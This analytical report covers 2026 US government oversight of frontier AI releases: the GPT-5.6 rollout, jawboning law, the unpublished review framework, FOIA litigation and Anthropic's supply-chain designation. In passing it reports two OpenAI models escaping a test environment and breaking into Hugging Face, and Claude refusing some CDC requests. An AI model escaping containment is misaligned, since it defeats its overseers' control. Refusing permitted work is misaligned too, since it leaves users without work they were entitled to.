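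The case for cooperation is stronger than Conner allows. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. It said in its statement that it was phasing the release partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that human testers were due to spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the full launch. Anthropic had also held back Mythos Preview in April without an order. A company might reasonably accept a two-week delay in return for free expert testing, less blame if something went wrong, and a quicker review next time.

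But OpenAI's choice could have been rational without being free, just as it is rational to hand a wallet to a mugger. Whether OpenAI chose freely depends on what it expected to happen if it refused, and nobody has reported an explicit threat.

The delay and the customer approvals probably have different explanations. OpenAI might well have accepted a short delay from any administration. But it had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios, and Altman publicly objected to this but complied. He probably agreed only because Lutnick had just shown what he could do to a rival. Kessler's testimony in July that companies now knew about his bureau's "tools" supports Conner's reading, though it came after OpenAI had agreed.

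Conner and others call the result de facto licensing. The comparison holds in some respects.

| Feature of a licensing system | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The company must ask before acting | OpenAI showed officials its plans and sent them customers' names |
| An official decides | OpenAI said it received a green light; the White House denies giving permission |
| The standard is public | No |
| The law punishes acting without a licence | No, but Commerce could have tried export controls |
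| A refused applicant can appeal | No known procedure |

The process had much of the force of a licence but none of the protections. In Roytburg and Nolan's article, Dean Ball describes it as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, which seems about right. Conner goes too far in writing that the July green light formalised government approval, since most of the problem is that nothing was formal. But he rightly warns that officials could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and turn down the Democratic one. There is no sign that anything like this happened with GPT-5.6, although some 20 companies did get a better tool than their competitors, who could not find out why. In October, the agencies had still not published their later framework, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

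### The law on informal pressure

American lawyers call this kind of official pressure jawboning. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), about a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers' suppliers lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban books, but its notices mentioned its power to recommend prosecution, and police officers followed up to ask what the supplier had done. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) explains that persuasion becomes coercion when a suggestion amounts to a command.

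The Court applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, allegedly told an insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped providing insurance linked to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Court held that an official may not use threats of regulatory sanctions to make a private company punish or suppress someone's speech.

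Courts disagree about how much pressure officials can apply before they violate the First Amendment. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, reads *Vullo* as a categorical rule that officials may never use a threat or a promised benefit to suppress speech that the government could not suppress directly, even if the threat is minor or fails. The federal appeals court for California, where OpenAI is based, took a narrower view in 2023 and looked for threats that "overwhelm the private party". Lakier thinks *Vullo* rejected that approach, but concedes that the justices did not expressly say so and that lower courts may not recognize it.

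A plaintiff would have to show that officials, in order to suppress speech, said something a reasonable listener would take as a threat or a promise. Judges look at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the message mentioned consequences, and how the listener understood it. Lutnick's power is the plaintiff's strongest evidence. The two White House offices that made the request could not have punished OpenAI, but Lutnick had used export controls against OpenAI's main rival 12 days before his call.

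OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, but that would not settle whether the government had coerced it. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), a sheriff pressed credit card companies to stop serving a website that carried sex advertisements. The appeals court in Chicago ruled against him even though the companies denied that he had coerced them.

The weak point in the argument is that Lutnick's warning to get more agencies' approval is ambiguous. It might have meant "or I will do to you what I did to Anthropic", or it might have meant that he didn't want one office to approve a model and another to recall it again. Officials are allowed to try to persuade. Lakier accepts, for instance, that they may appeal to a news organisation's sense of civic duty when asking it to withhold something that could harm national security.

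A bigger obstacle is that *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and the government can pressure companies about many other things. In 1962 President Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them from raising prices. People called that jawboning too, but steel prices are not speech. OpenAI would need to persuade a judge that releasing GPT-5.6 counts as speech, as publishing a book does.

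### Whether releasing a model is protected expression

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a mathematician challenged the requirement because it stopped him from publishing his encryption program. He won, and an appeals panel agreed that source code, which programmers read and write, can be protected expression. The panel did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher point out that the panel's decision is not binding precedent.

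They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This seems sensible, since people don't learn anything by reading billions of weights. They also think it probably protects text that people use a model to produce, but does not give the model speech rights. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, takes a broader view. It argued in its response to the action against Anthropic that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns, because people need such tools to express themselves. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, if they are rational and evenhanded.

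The dispute over weights matters little for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI planned to sell the model's answers, not publish its weights. A user who asks about a medical treatment or drafts a political speech is plainly receiving information or preparing to speak. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog writing about a different dispute, argues that OpenAI may cut off a ChatGPT user, but that a court order requiring it to do so would raise a First Amendment question. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have picked 20 customers by itself without constitutional difficulty, and the difficulty arises because officials approved them.

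The government would reply that its concern was what the model does. Working attack code is text that also breaks into computers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld a ban on posting it, because the law targeted the program's function. Courts examine such laws less strictly than laws that target ideas. This argument is strong for attack code but weaker for a general model, since most of its users never ask about hacking. Officials would have to explain why they could not allow a public release of GPT-5.6 with its hacking functions blocked.

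If the release is speech, an official order to delay it would look like a prior restraint, which stops expression before it reaches an audience instead of punishing it afterwards. An order can count as one even if the delay is as short as the 13 days the public waited for GPT-5.6. When the government sued to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, courts held up the series for about two weeks before the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper.

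Mark and Scher distinguish between two kinds of prior restraint. A ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licensing system for releasing models or selling access to them would be an administrative prior restraint, which they think courts would probably allow because a formal process contains safeguards for the applicant. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which requires a film censor to decide within a short, fixed time and to go to court to block a film, and requires the court to rule promptly.

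This argument supports a licensing law much better than it supports what happened to OpenAI. The officials who reviewed GPT-5.6 had no deadline, published no standard and did not have to justify themselves to a judge. An informal process is exempt from these requirements only if it is truly voluntary, since a publisher who agrees to wait has not been restrained. The government's First Amendment defence would therefore depend heavily on whether OpenAI agreed voluntarily, the same disputed fact as in its defence under *Vullo*.

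Approving customers is easier to criticise than delaying the release for everyone, which has an obvious link to safety testing. If the list of approved customers has no criteria, an official could favour friends or shut out critics without outsiders being able to tell.

### Why a lawsuit is unlikely

OpenAI is the natural plaintiff but has strong reasons not to sue. Lakier observes that the direct targets of jawboning seldom go to court, because the officials they would be suing can approve mergers, open investigations and create other difficulties for them. The National Rifle Association sued Vullo, but the insurers she had pressured did not. OpenAI also knew it would soon have another model to release and wanted officials to review it quickly.

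The company would also have gained little by suing. Congress lets people claim damages from state officials who violate the First Amendment but has created no such right against federal officials. A judge could have ordered the government to stop interfering, but the models would have been on sale by the time a case was under way.

A customer left off the list who sued the government would have to show that officials caused the exclusion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that government pressure caused particular removals or was likely to do so again. The customer could prove causation more easily than most, since OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request, but would still have to show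 that officials had kept that particular customer off the list. Future harm would also be harder to show after July 9, when the list was no longer in use.

Disclosure would help. FIRE, a free-speech group, has proposed a law requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content, but it might not cover a request to delay a launch. A much simpler step would be for officials to tell companies that a request is voluntary. Before the Supreme Court decided *Murthy*, the FBI adopted guidelines telling its staff to make clear to platforms that its information and advice were not orders. A one-line letter in June confirming that OpenAI could refuse without consequences would have helped the government's case more than the White House's July statement did.

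### Why a request may not be final agency action

A challenge under the APA would probably fail the first requirement, that the action come from an agency. Courts do not count White House staff whose sole job is to advise the president as agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices that made the request, might qualify because a court treated its predecessor as an agency in *Soucie v. David* (1971), and the Commerce Department certainly qualifies.

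The harder requirement is finality. *Bennett v. Spear* requires a finished decision with legal consequences. Feedback on a list of names does not look like a finished decision when OpenAI expected to lengthen the list the following week. The feedback also does not appear to have had legal consequences, since OpenAI would have broken no law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26.

Practical pressure alone usually does not make an agency's request a final action. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2005), builders challenged a federal agency's recommended method of surveying land for a rare butterfly, arguing that landowners had little real choice but to follow it. The appeals court in Washington held that the recommendations were not final action because they did not change anyone's legal obligations. The government could make the same argument about its request to OpenAI.

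A plaintiff's best reply is *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016). The Corps had told a company that its land contained protected waters. The Supreme Court held that this was final agency action, partly because a finding of no protected waters would have shielded the company from some government lawsuits for five years. If approval from Commerce protected a developer from export controls, withholding it would also have legal consequences. But nobody has said that OpenAI's approval gave it that protection, and Anthropic's reported approval for Fable 5 did not.

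The First Amendment claim does not require final agency action. In *Trudeau v. FTC* (2006), the same appeals court considered a free-speech claim over a press release without it, although the plaintiff lost on the merits. Someone challenging a request like the one to OpenAI would therefore do better to argue coercion directly. They would need evidence of what officials said on the phone, which the officials and OpenAI have.

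## The unpublished framework of August 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave the agencies until August 1 to write the voluntary framework for unreleased models. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the document with selected companies the next day and told them the White House would not publish it. At the end of October the government refused to release any of the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for it. Outsiders know the text mainly from people who attended the briefing, where officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it.

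### Confirmed facts and unnamed sources

| Question | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework exist? | Yes, as a seven-page document dated July 31 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft |
| Which models count? | No public definition | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks |
| Do open-weight models count? | No public answer | Not at present |
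| Who are the trusted partners? | Customers of the developers, with the names withheld | Unclear whether foreign governments can qualify |
| Has a company used it? | OpenAI says it submitted its Astra model | Companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement |

The strongest evidence is the government's own list of the records it is withholding. An agency that refuses to release records in a lawsuit must normally describe each one and explain why it is exempt. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) did so on October 30, in an index that Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. One record is the framework itself, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages to AI developers (27 emails and one Commerce Department letter) that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

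According to the index, these partners come from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials clear them, which partly answers the question that the GPT-5.6 preview left open. A hospital that isn't a developer's customer apparently cannot become a partner on its own.

The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they had a framework. Altman told his staff on June 25 that the government would approve access customer by customer, and the Commerce letter may well be the one Lutnick sent Anthropic on June 26. The index is much more consistent with Altman's account than with the White House's July statement that companies needed no permission.

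Trump's order covers models whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. People briefed on the August 4 meetings told Axios that the framework instead covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either term. If they are right, officials have replaced a measured threshold with a general description and broadened the risks covered from hacking to national security in general. Officials could still use the classified test to decide whether a model is risky enough, but the official who announced that the framework was complete did not mention the test.

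A month later, a source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". That may be enough for three laboratories whose staff talk to officials every week, but it gives a fourth company little help in working out whether its next model is covered.

Axios' sources also said that developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release, and that officials from several parts of the administration will examine it. According to the sources, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees would have limited access during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. Such a limit would considerably hamper a company that uses its best model to write code, although it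 might apply only to the copy that the government examines.

Altman said publicly that OpenAI had submitted Astra, its first model to reach the highest cyber-risk level in its own safety rules, for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the company nor the administration has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Altman's statement is evidence that OpenAI took part, but outsiders cannot tell how long officials had the model or whether they found anything that OpenAI then fixed.

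The framework also has no procedure for companies to publicly report harm caused by an unreleased model, Axios' sources said. This was already a practical problem by August, because two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a review of nearly finished models would have come too late to prevent it.

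### Open-weight models and foreign governments

News reports agree that the framework does not cover open-weight models for now, and differ mostly about future coverage. Axios reported that the framework excludes them and that it states that nothing in it restricts an open model after release. The Daily Signal, citing people familiar with the same briefing, reported that officials were considering adding them later. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The statement Axios described does not answer that question because it concerns models already released.

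The exemption for open models is odd on safety grounds. A review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, so an ability that officials examined in a closed model in August could be free to download in an unreviewed open model by the following spring.

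The best defence is that a voluntary review would miss many of the best open models, because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba make them and would not submit them to the US government. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy makes this point in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), where he calls the framework a mechanism for cooperation before release. A review that only American open-weight developers went through would slow them down without keeping the same capabilities from anyone. This argument depends on Chinese open models matching American ones, so it is weak for an American open model that is well ahead of them.

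Lobbying may also have played a part. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, sent staff to the briefing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before. These contacts do not show that he asked for the exemption or that officials granted it for his sake. It is also unclear whether open-weight developers gained from the exemption, since some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

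Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond. When discussing Astra, Altman said that close work with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important. But a company can give British testers a model under its own agreement with them, even if Washington has not listed Britain as a partner. The withheld messages would probably show whether any foreign government qualifies.

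### The objections

In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that also wrote to the White House, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

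Two Democratic senators asked officials in October about industry's influence on the text, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. They had reason to ask, because the three leading laboratories had commented on a draft. Agencies normally consult the companies that know most about a technology, but an ordinary rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act would have let the laboratories' competitors comment too. For this framework, officials chose whom to consult, and the rest of the industry cannot read the text.

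Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's order, through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He is right about "arbitrary", at least in the sense of unpredictable, since under Biden's order a developer could multiply three numbers to learn whether it had to report. "Burdensome" is harder to judge. The new framework is voluntary, but it can hold up a finished model for a month, whereas Biden's compulsory order required only reports.

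Stan (2026) objects to the framework on competition grounds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A start-up that cannot tell whether its next model is covered cannot plan a launch date around a 30-day review, or budget for secure storage and access logs. This probably affects few firms today, since Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. The uncertainty hurts companies just reaching the frontier, the competitors that the leading laboratories have most reason to worry about. The leading laboratories' customers also benefit if partners are chosen from lists those laboratories submit.

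Secrecy also undermines the framework's reliance on volunteers, because it is hard to recruit widely when only invited firms have seen the terms. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

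### How much secrecy the government needs

The White House has argued that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. People defending the decision told The Daily Signal that the document was still evolving. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thinks the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that the government would want to keep this use private anyway.

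These reasons for secrecy are stronger in some cases than in others. They are strong for the test, and even Hickok concedes that keeping it secret has a purpose. They also apply to what officials learn from a particular model.

The arguments for secrecy are weak when applied to the procedures. Publishing where to send a model, who may handle it, how long a review takes and what happens to the developer's trade secrets would reveal nothing about hacking. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". He seems right, except that details of how the government stores a model could help a thief. Officials could remove those details and publish the rest. The argument that the document is still evolving is even weaker, since officials can revise it after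 publication.

Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a separate question from whether to publish the criteria for choosing them. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of everyone holding an unreleased hacking model to find the least protected copy. Customer lists are also commercially sensitive. But Anthropic named many of its Glasswing partners, so the danger cannot be overwhelming in every case. Publishing the criteria would raise neither concern, and companies that officials did not choose could learn what they would have to change.

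### Why the vagueness doctrine has little grip

Courts strike down vague laws to ensure fair notice and to restrain enforcers. The Supreme Court relied on fair notice in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), when it set aside findings of indecency against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity after the programmes aired. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it struck down a California law that required people stopped on the street to produce "credible and reliable" identification, because each police officer could decide what was good enough.

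The reported definition of a covered model relies on two vague terms. "State-of-the-art" means something different after every major release, and a model might lead in biology while lagging in hacking. "National-security risk" leaves nearly everything to the official applying it. If Congress made it a crime to release a covered model without a review and didn't define the term further, a court would probably narrow the law or strike it down.

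But the framework, like the order behind it, imposes no penalties. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the federal sentencing guidelines cannot be void for vagueness, because they advise judges without fixing the sentences they may impose. A vagueness challenge to a voluntary framework for software companies would be even less promising, since the sentencing guidelines influence how long people spend in prison.

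Even a small penalty could change this. The Commission had not fined Fox, but it could have counted the finding against the company when setting later penalties, and the Court thought that was enough. If an agency recorded that a developer had bypassed the framework and used that record against it in a later enforcement case, the developer would have a similar argument. Kessler's remark in July that companies knew about his bureau's "tools" suggests that this could happen.

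Commerce would probably use those tools by sending another letter naming a model, as Lutnick did in June. Such a letter is clear about what it forbids, so the developer's main complaint would be that it could not have predicted the letter. That complaint fits the vagueness doctrine poorly.

An organisation that officials rejected as a partner would have an even weaker case, since it has lost only a benefit. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), artists challenged a law telling a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it awarded grants. The Supreme Court admitted that the wording was opaque and might have been a serious problem in a criminal statute, but upheld it because the government was acting as a patron, handing out its own money. That reasoning does not fully apply here, because officials who clear partners decide who may buy a private company's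 product. A bank could fairly argue that this is closer to regulation than to patronage.

The bank would then need to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Courts treat a government benefit as property only if some rule limits officials' discretion to refuse it. The bank is complaining that the criteria are unpublished, but without published criteria it cannot point to any such rule, so its claim fails.

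### The duty to publish rules

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires each federal agency to publish its procedures, including informal ones, and its substantive rules and general policies in the Federal Register, even if nobody requests them (5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1)). If an agency fails to publish material it was required to publish, it may not require anyone to follow that material, or let it adversely affect them, unless they had "actual and timely notice" of the terms.

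In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Bureau of Indian Affairs could not use an unpublished eligibility rule to deny welfare payments to a Native American couple in Arizona. The Bureau had refused the payments because the couple lived outside their reservation, a restriction that appeared only in an internal manual. The Court relied partly on the duty to publish.

The companies at the August 4 briefing probably had actual notice of the framework's main terms, though this is arguable for details they had to remember because they could not copy the document. A developer that was not invited had no notice. If an agency refused to review that developer's model or treated the developer as uncooperative because it had missed a step in the framework, the developer would have a good argument under section 552(a)(1).

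A rejected partner, such as a bank, could cite *Ruiz* because it too would have lost a benefit under criteria it never saw. But its case would be weaker, because Congress had provided money for people like the Ruiz family, whereas no statute entitles a bank to early use of an AI model. Even if the bank won, a judge would probably tell the officials not to rely on the secret criteria rather than order them to approve the bank.

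The government could reply that the framework is an arrangement with the companies that join, not a policy of general application. This is plausible for some of its terms, but the duty to publish procedures is not limited to policies of general application. A better reply would be that the framework is classified, because FOIA's first exemption removes properly classified matters from the whole section, including both the duty to publish and the duty to answer requests.

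A lawsuit over this exemption is under way. On September 1, Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked a federal court in Washington to speed up requests it had made to four agencies in August. Its filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), argues that Trump's order classifies only the benchmarking and that the framework appears to be unclassified. The group narrowed its requests in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then withheld everything, despite an agreement reached that month.

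ONCD claims in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with officials' actions in the summer, when they circulated a draft to companies and accepted the companies' edits. When Axios asked about publication in August, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Perhaps the official was speaking imprecisely, or perhaps someone classified the document later. The 2009 executive order on classified information allows officials to classify a record after someone requests it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. A judge can read the seven pages privately to check, although judges usually defer to the government about what would harm national security.

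The other exemptions the government claims for the framework look weaker. It cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework themselves. It also claims privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The privilege for deliberations protects discussion before a decision but generally not the resulting policy. The privilege for presidential communications could be a more serious obstacle if Trump or his close advisers received the document. The government has a much better argument for withholding the messages naming partners, since it drew the names from customer lists and FOIA exempts confidential commercial information.

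The index lists only one record in response to the request about legal authority, a draft executive order dated May 24. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the government set up the process without legal authority "of any kind". That claim is too strong if the process is truly voluntary, because an order directed only at officials needs no statute. Still, if officials did analyse their authority to approve a private company's customers, one would expect a later record of that analysis.

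Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. If Protect Democracy wins, it will receive the framework and can post it online. But it cannot use FOIA to make the agencies publish the text themselves, because the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Kennecott Utah Copper v. Department of the Interior* (1996) that the Act does not let judges order publication in the Federal Register.

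### A public accord that defines no model

On September 29, while the framework was still secret, Trump presented a second voluntary arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is public. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

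The companies promised four layers of oversight. They will monitor what their models can do and prevent them from breaking into other systems, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of the board in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord also does not define a covered model. Like the CAISI agreements, it applies to named companies, and each company can decide which of its models are "frontier" enough to need the controls.

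The accord does not replace the framework, because it gives the government no early access to models and creates no trusted partners. But its publication has practical value. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 officials met the signatories and announced dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
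| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A reporter can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor, but nobody outside the August briefing can ask a comparable question about the framework. Public promises may also have some legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice. Such a case would be difficult to bring over wording this loose, and harder still over a commitment to "aim" for a meeting.

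Trump also signed an executive order on September 29 directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. It is unclear whether officials met the November 28 deadline. A definition may not help developers decide whether to submit a model. If the new term replaces the old one, it has to cover everything from chatbots to mail-sorting software, and officials would still need a narrower test for the few models they want to see before release.

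## The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic: how courts review such decisions

In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began removing Claude, its AI model, from defence work. The designation concerned government purchasing rather than the release of models, and Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public. Anthropic sued, and the case matters here because judges had to decide how closely to examine an official's national-security judgement about an AI company. No court has yet ruled on the legality of the June export letters, the limited preview of GPT-5.6 or the August framework.

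### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed uses such as offensive hacking, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how this arrangement broke down.

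In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

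Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using the company's products. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on March 3.

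### Two purchasing statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the department exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
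| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company beforehand | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the Secretary may postpone if the need is urgent |
| Notice to Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Where the company sues | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |
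| Result for Anthropic | Won in August 2026 | Lost in September 2026 |

On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into contracts. A standard clause forbids contractors to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the question of whether this covers a human-resources tool that runs on Claude, and predicts that some contractors will avoid the question by dropping Anthropic entirely. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

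### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because the 2018 Act has a separate procedure for judicial review. As Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a company has 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other suit, before Judge Rita Lin in California, challenged the designation under section 3252, Trump's directive, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She suspended all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27.

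Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial dealings in the Secretary's post. It argued that the post therefore could not be read literally and was not a reviewable decision. Lin answered that this argument would let an agency escape review because it had acted without authority. She treated the post as final agency action because it came from the Secretary himself and took effect at once.

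Hegseth had also skipped steps. He wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered them. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

The department's only analysis was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin took this change of argument as one sign that officials had invented their reasons after the decision. Another was an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after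 the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The memo was Anthropic's best evidence for its First Amendment claim. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, and that the government had not shown it would have taken them anyway. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before officials excluded it from federal work.

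The government asked for deference because the case involved national security. Lin accepted that courts owe it some, but she required an articulable reason to suspect sabotage and found none. Under her ruling, the department can still use ordinary contracting to stop buying Claude, but it cannot do so by calling Anthropic a potential saboteur under section 3252.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of section 4713 when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. He distinguished Lin's case because section 3252 requires an "adversary" and uses words that more clearly suggest hostility.

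Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and would have limited it to deliberate subversion or deception. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national-security threat.

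Katsas has a real argument, since Congress must have meant something by replacing "adversary" in one statute with "any person" in the other. But Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading almost any safety measure could count as manipulation if it blocked something officials wanted. National Law Review adds that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could qualify too. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the precedent troubling.

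The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same episodes. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit cited such refusals as evidence that Claude might not perform when needed. It was also concerned about a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation, although Lin found that Anthropic had told the department it did not object.

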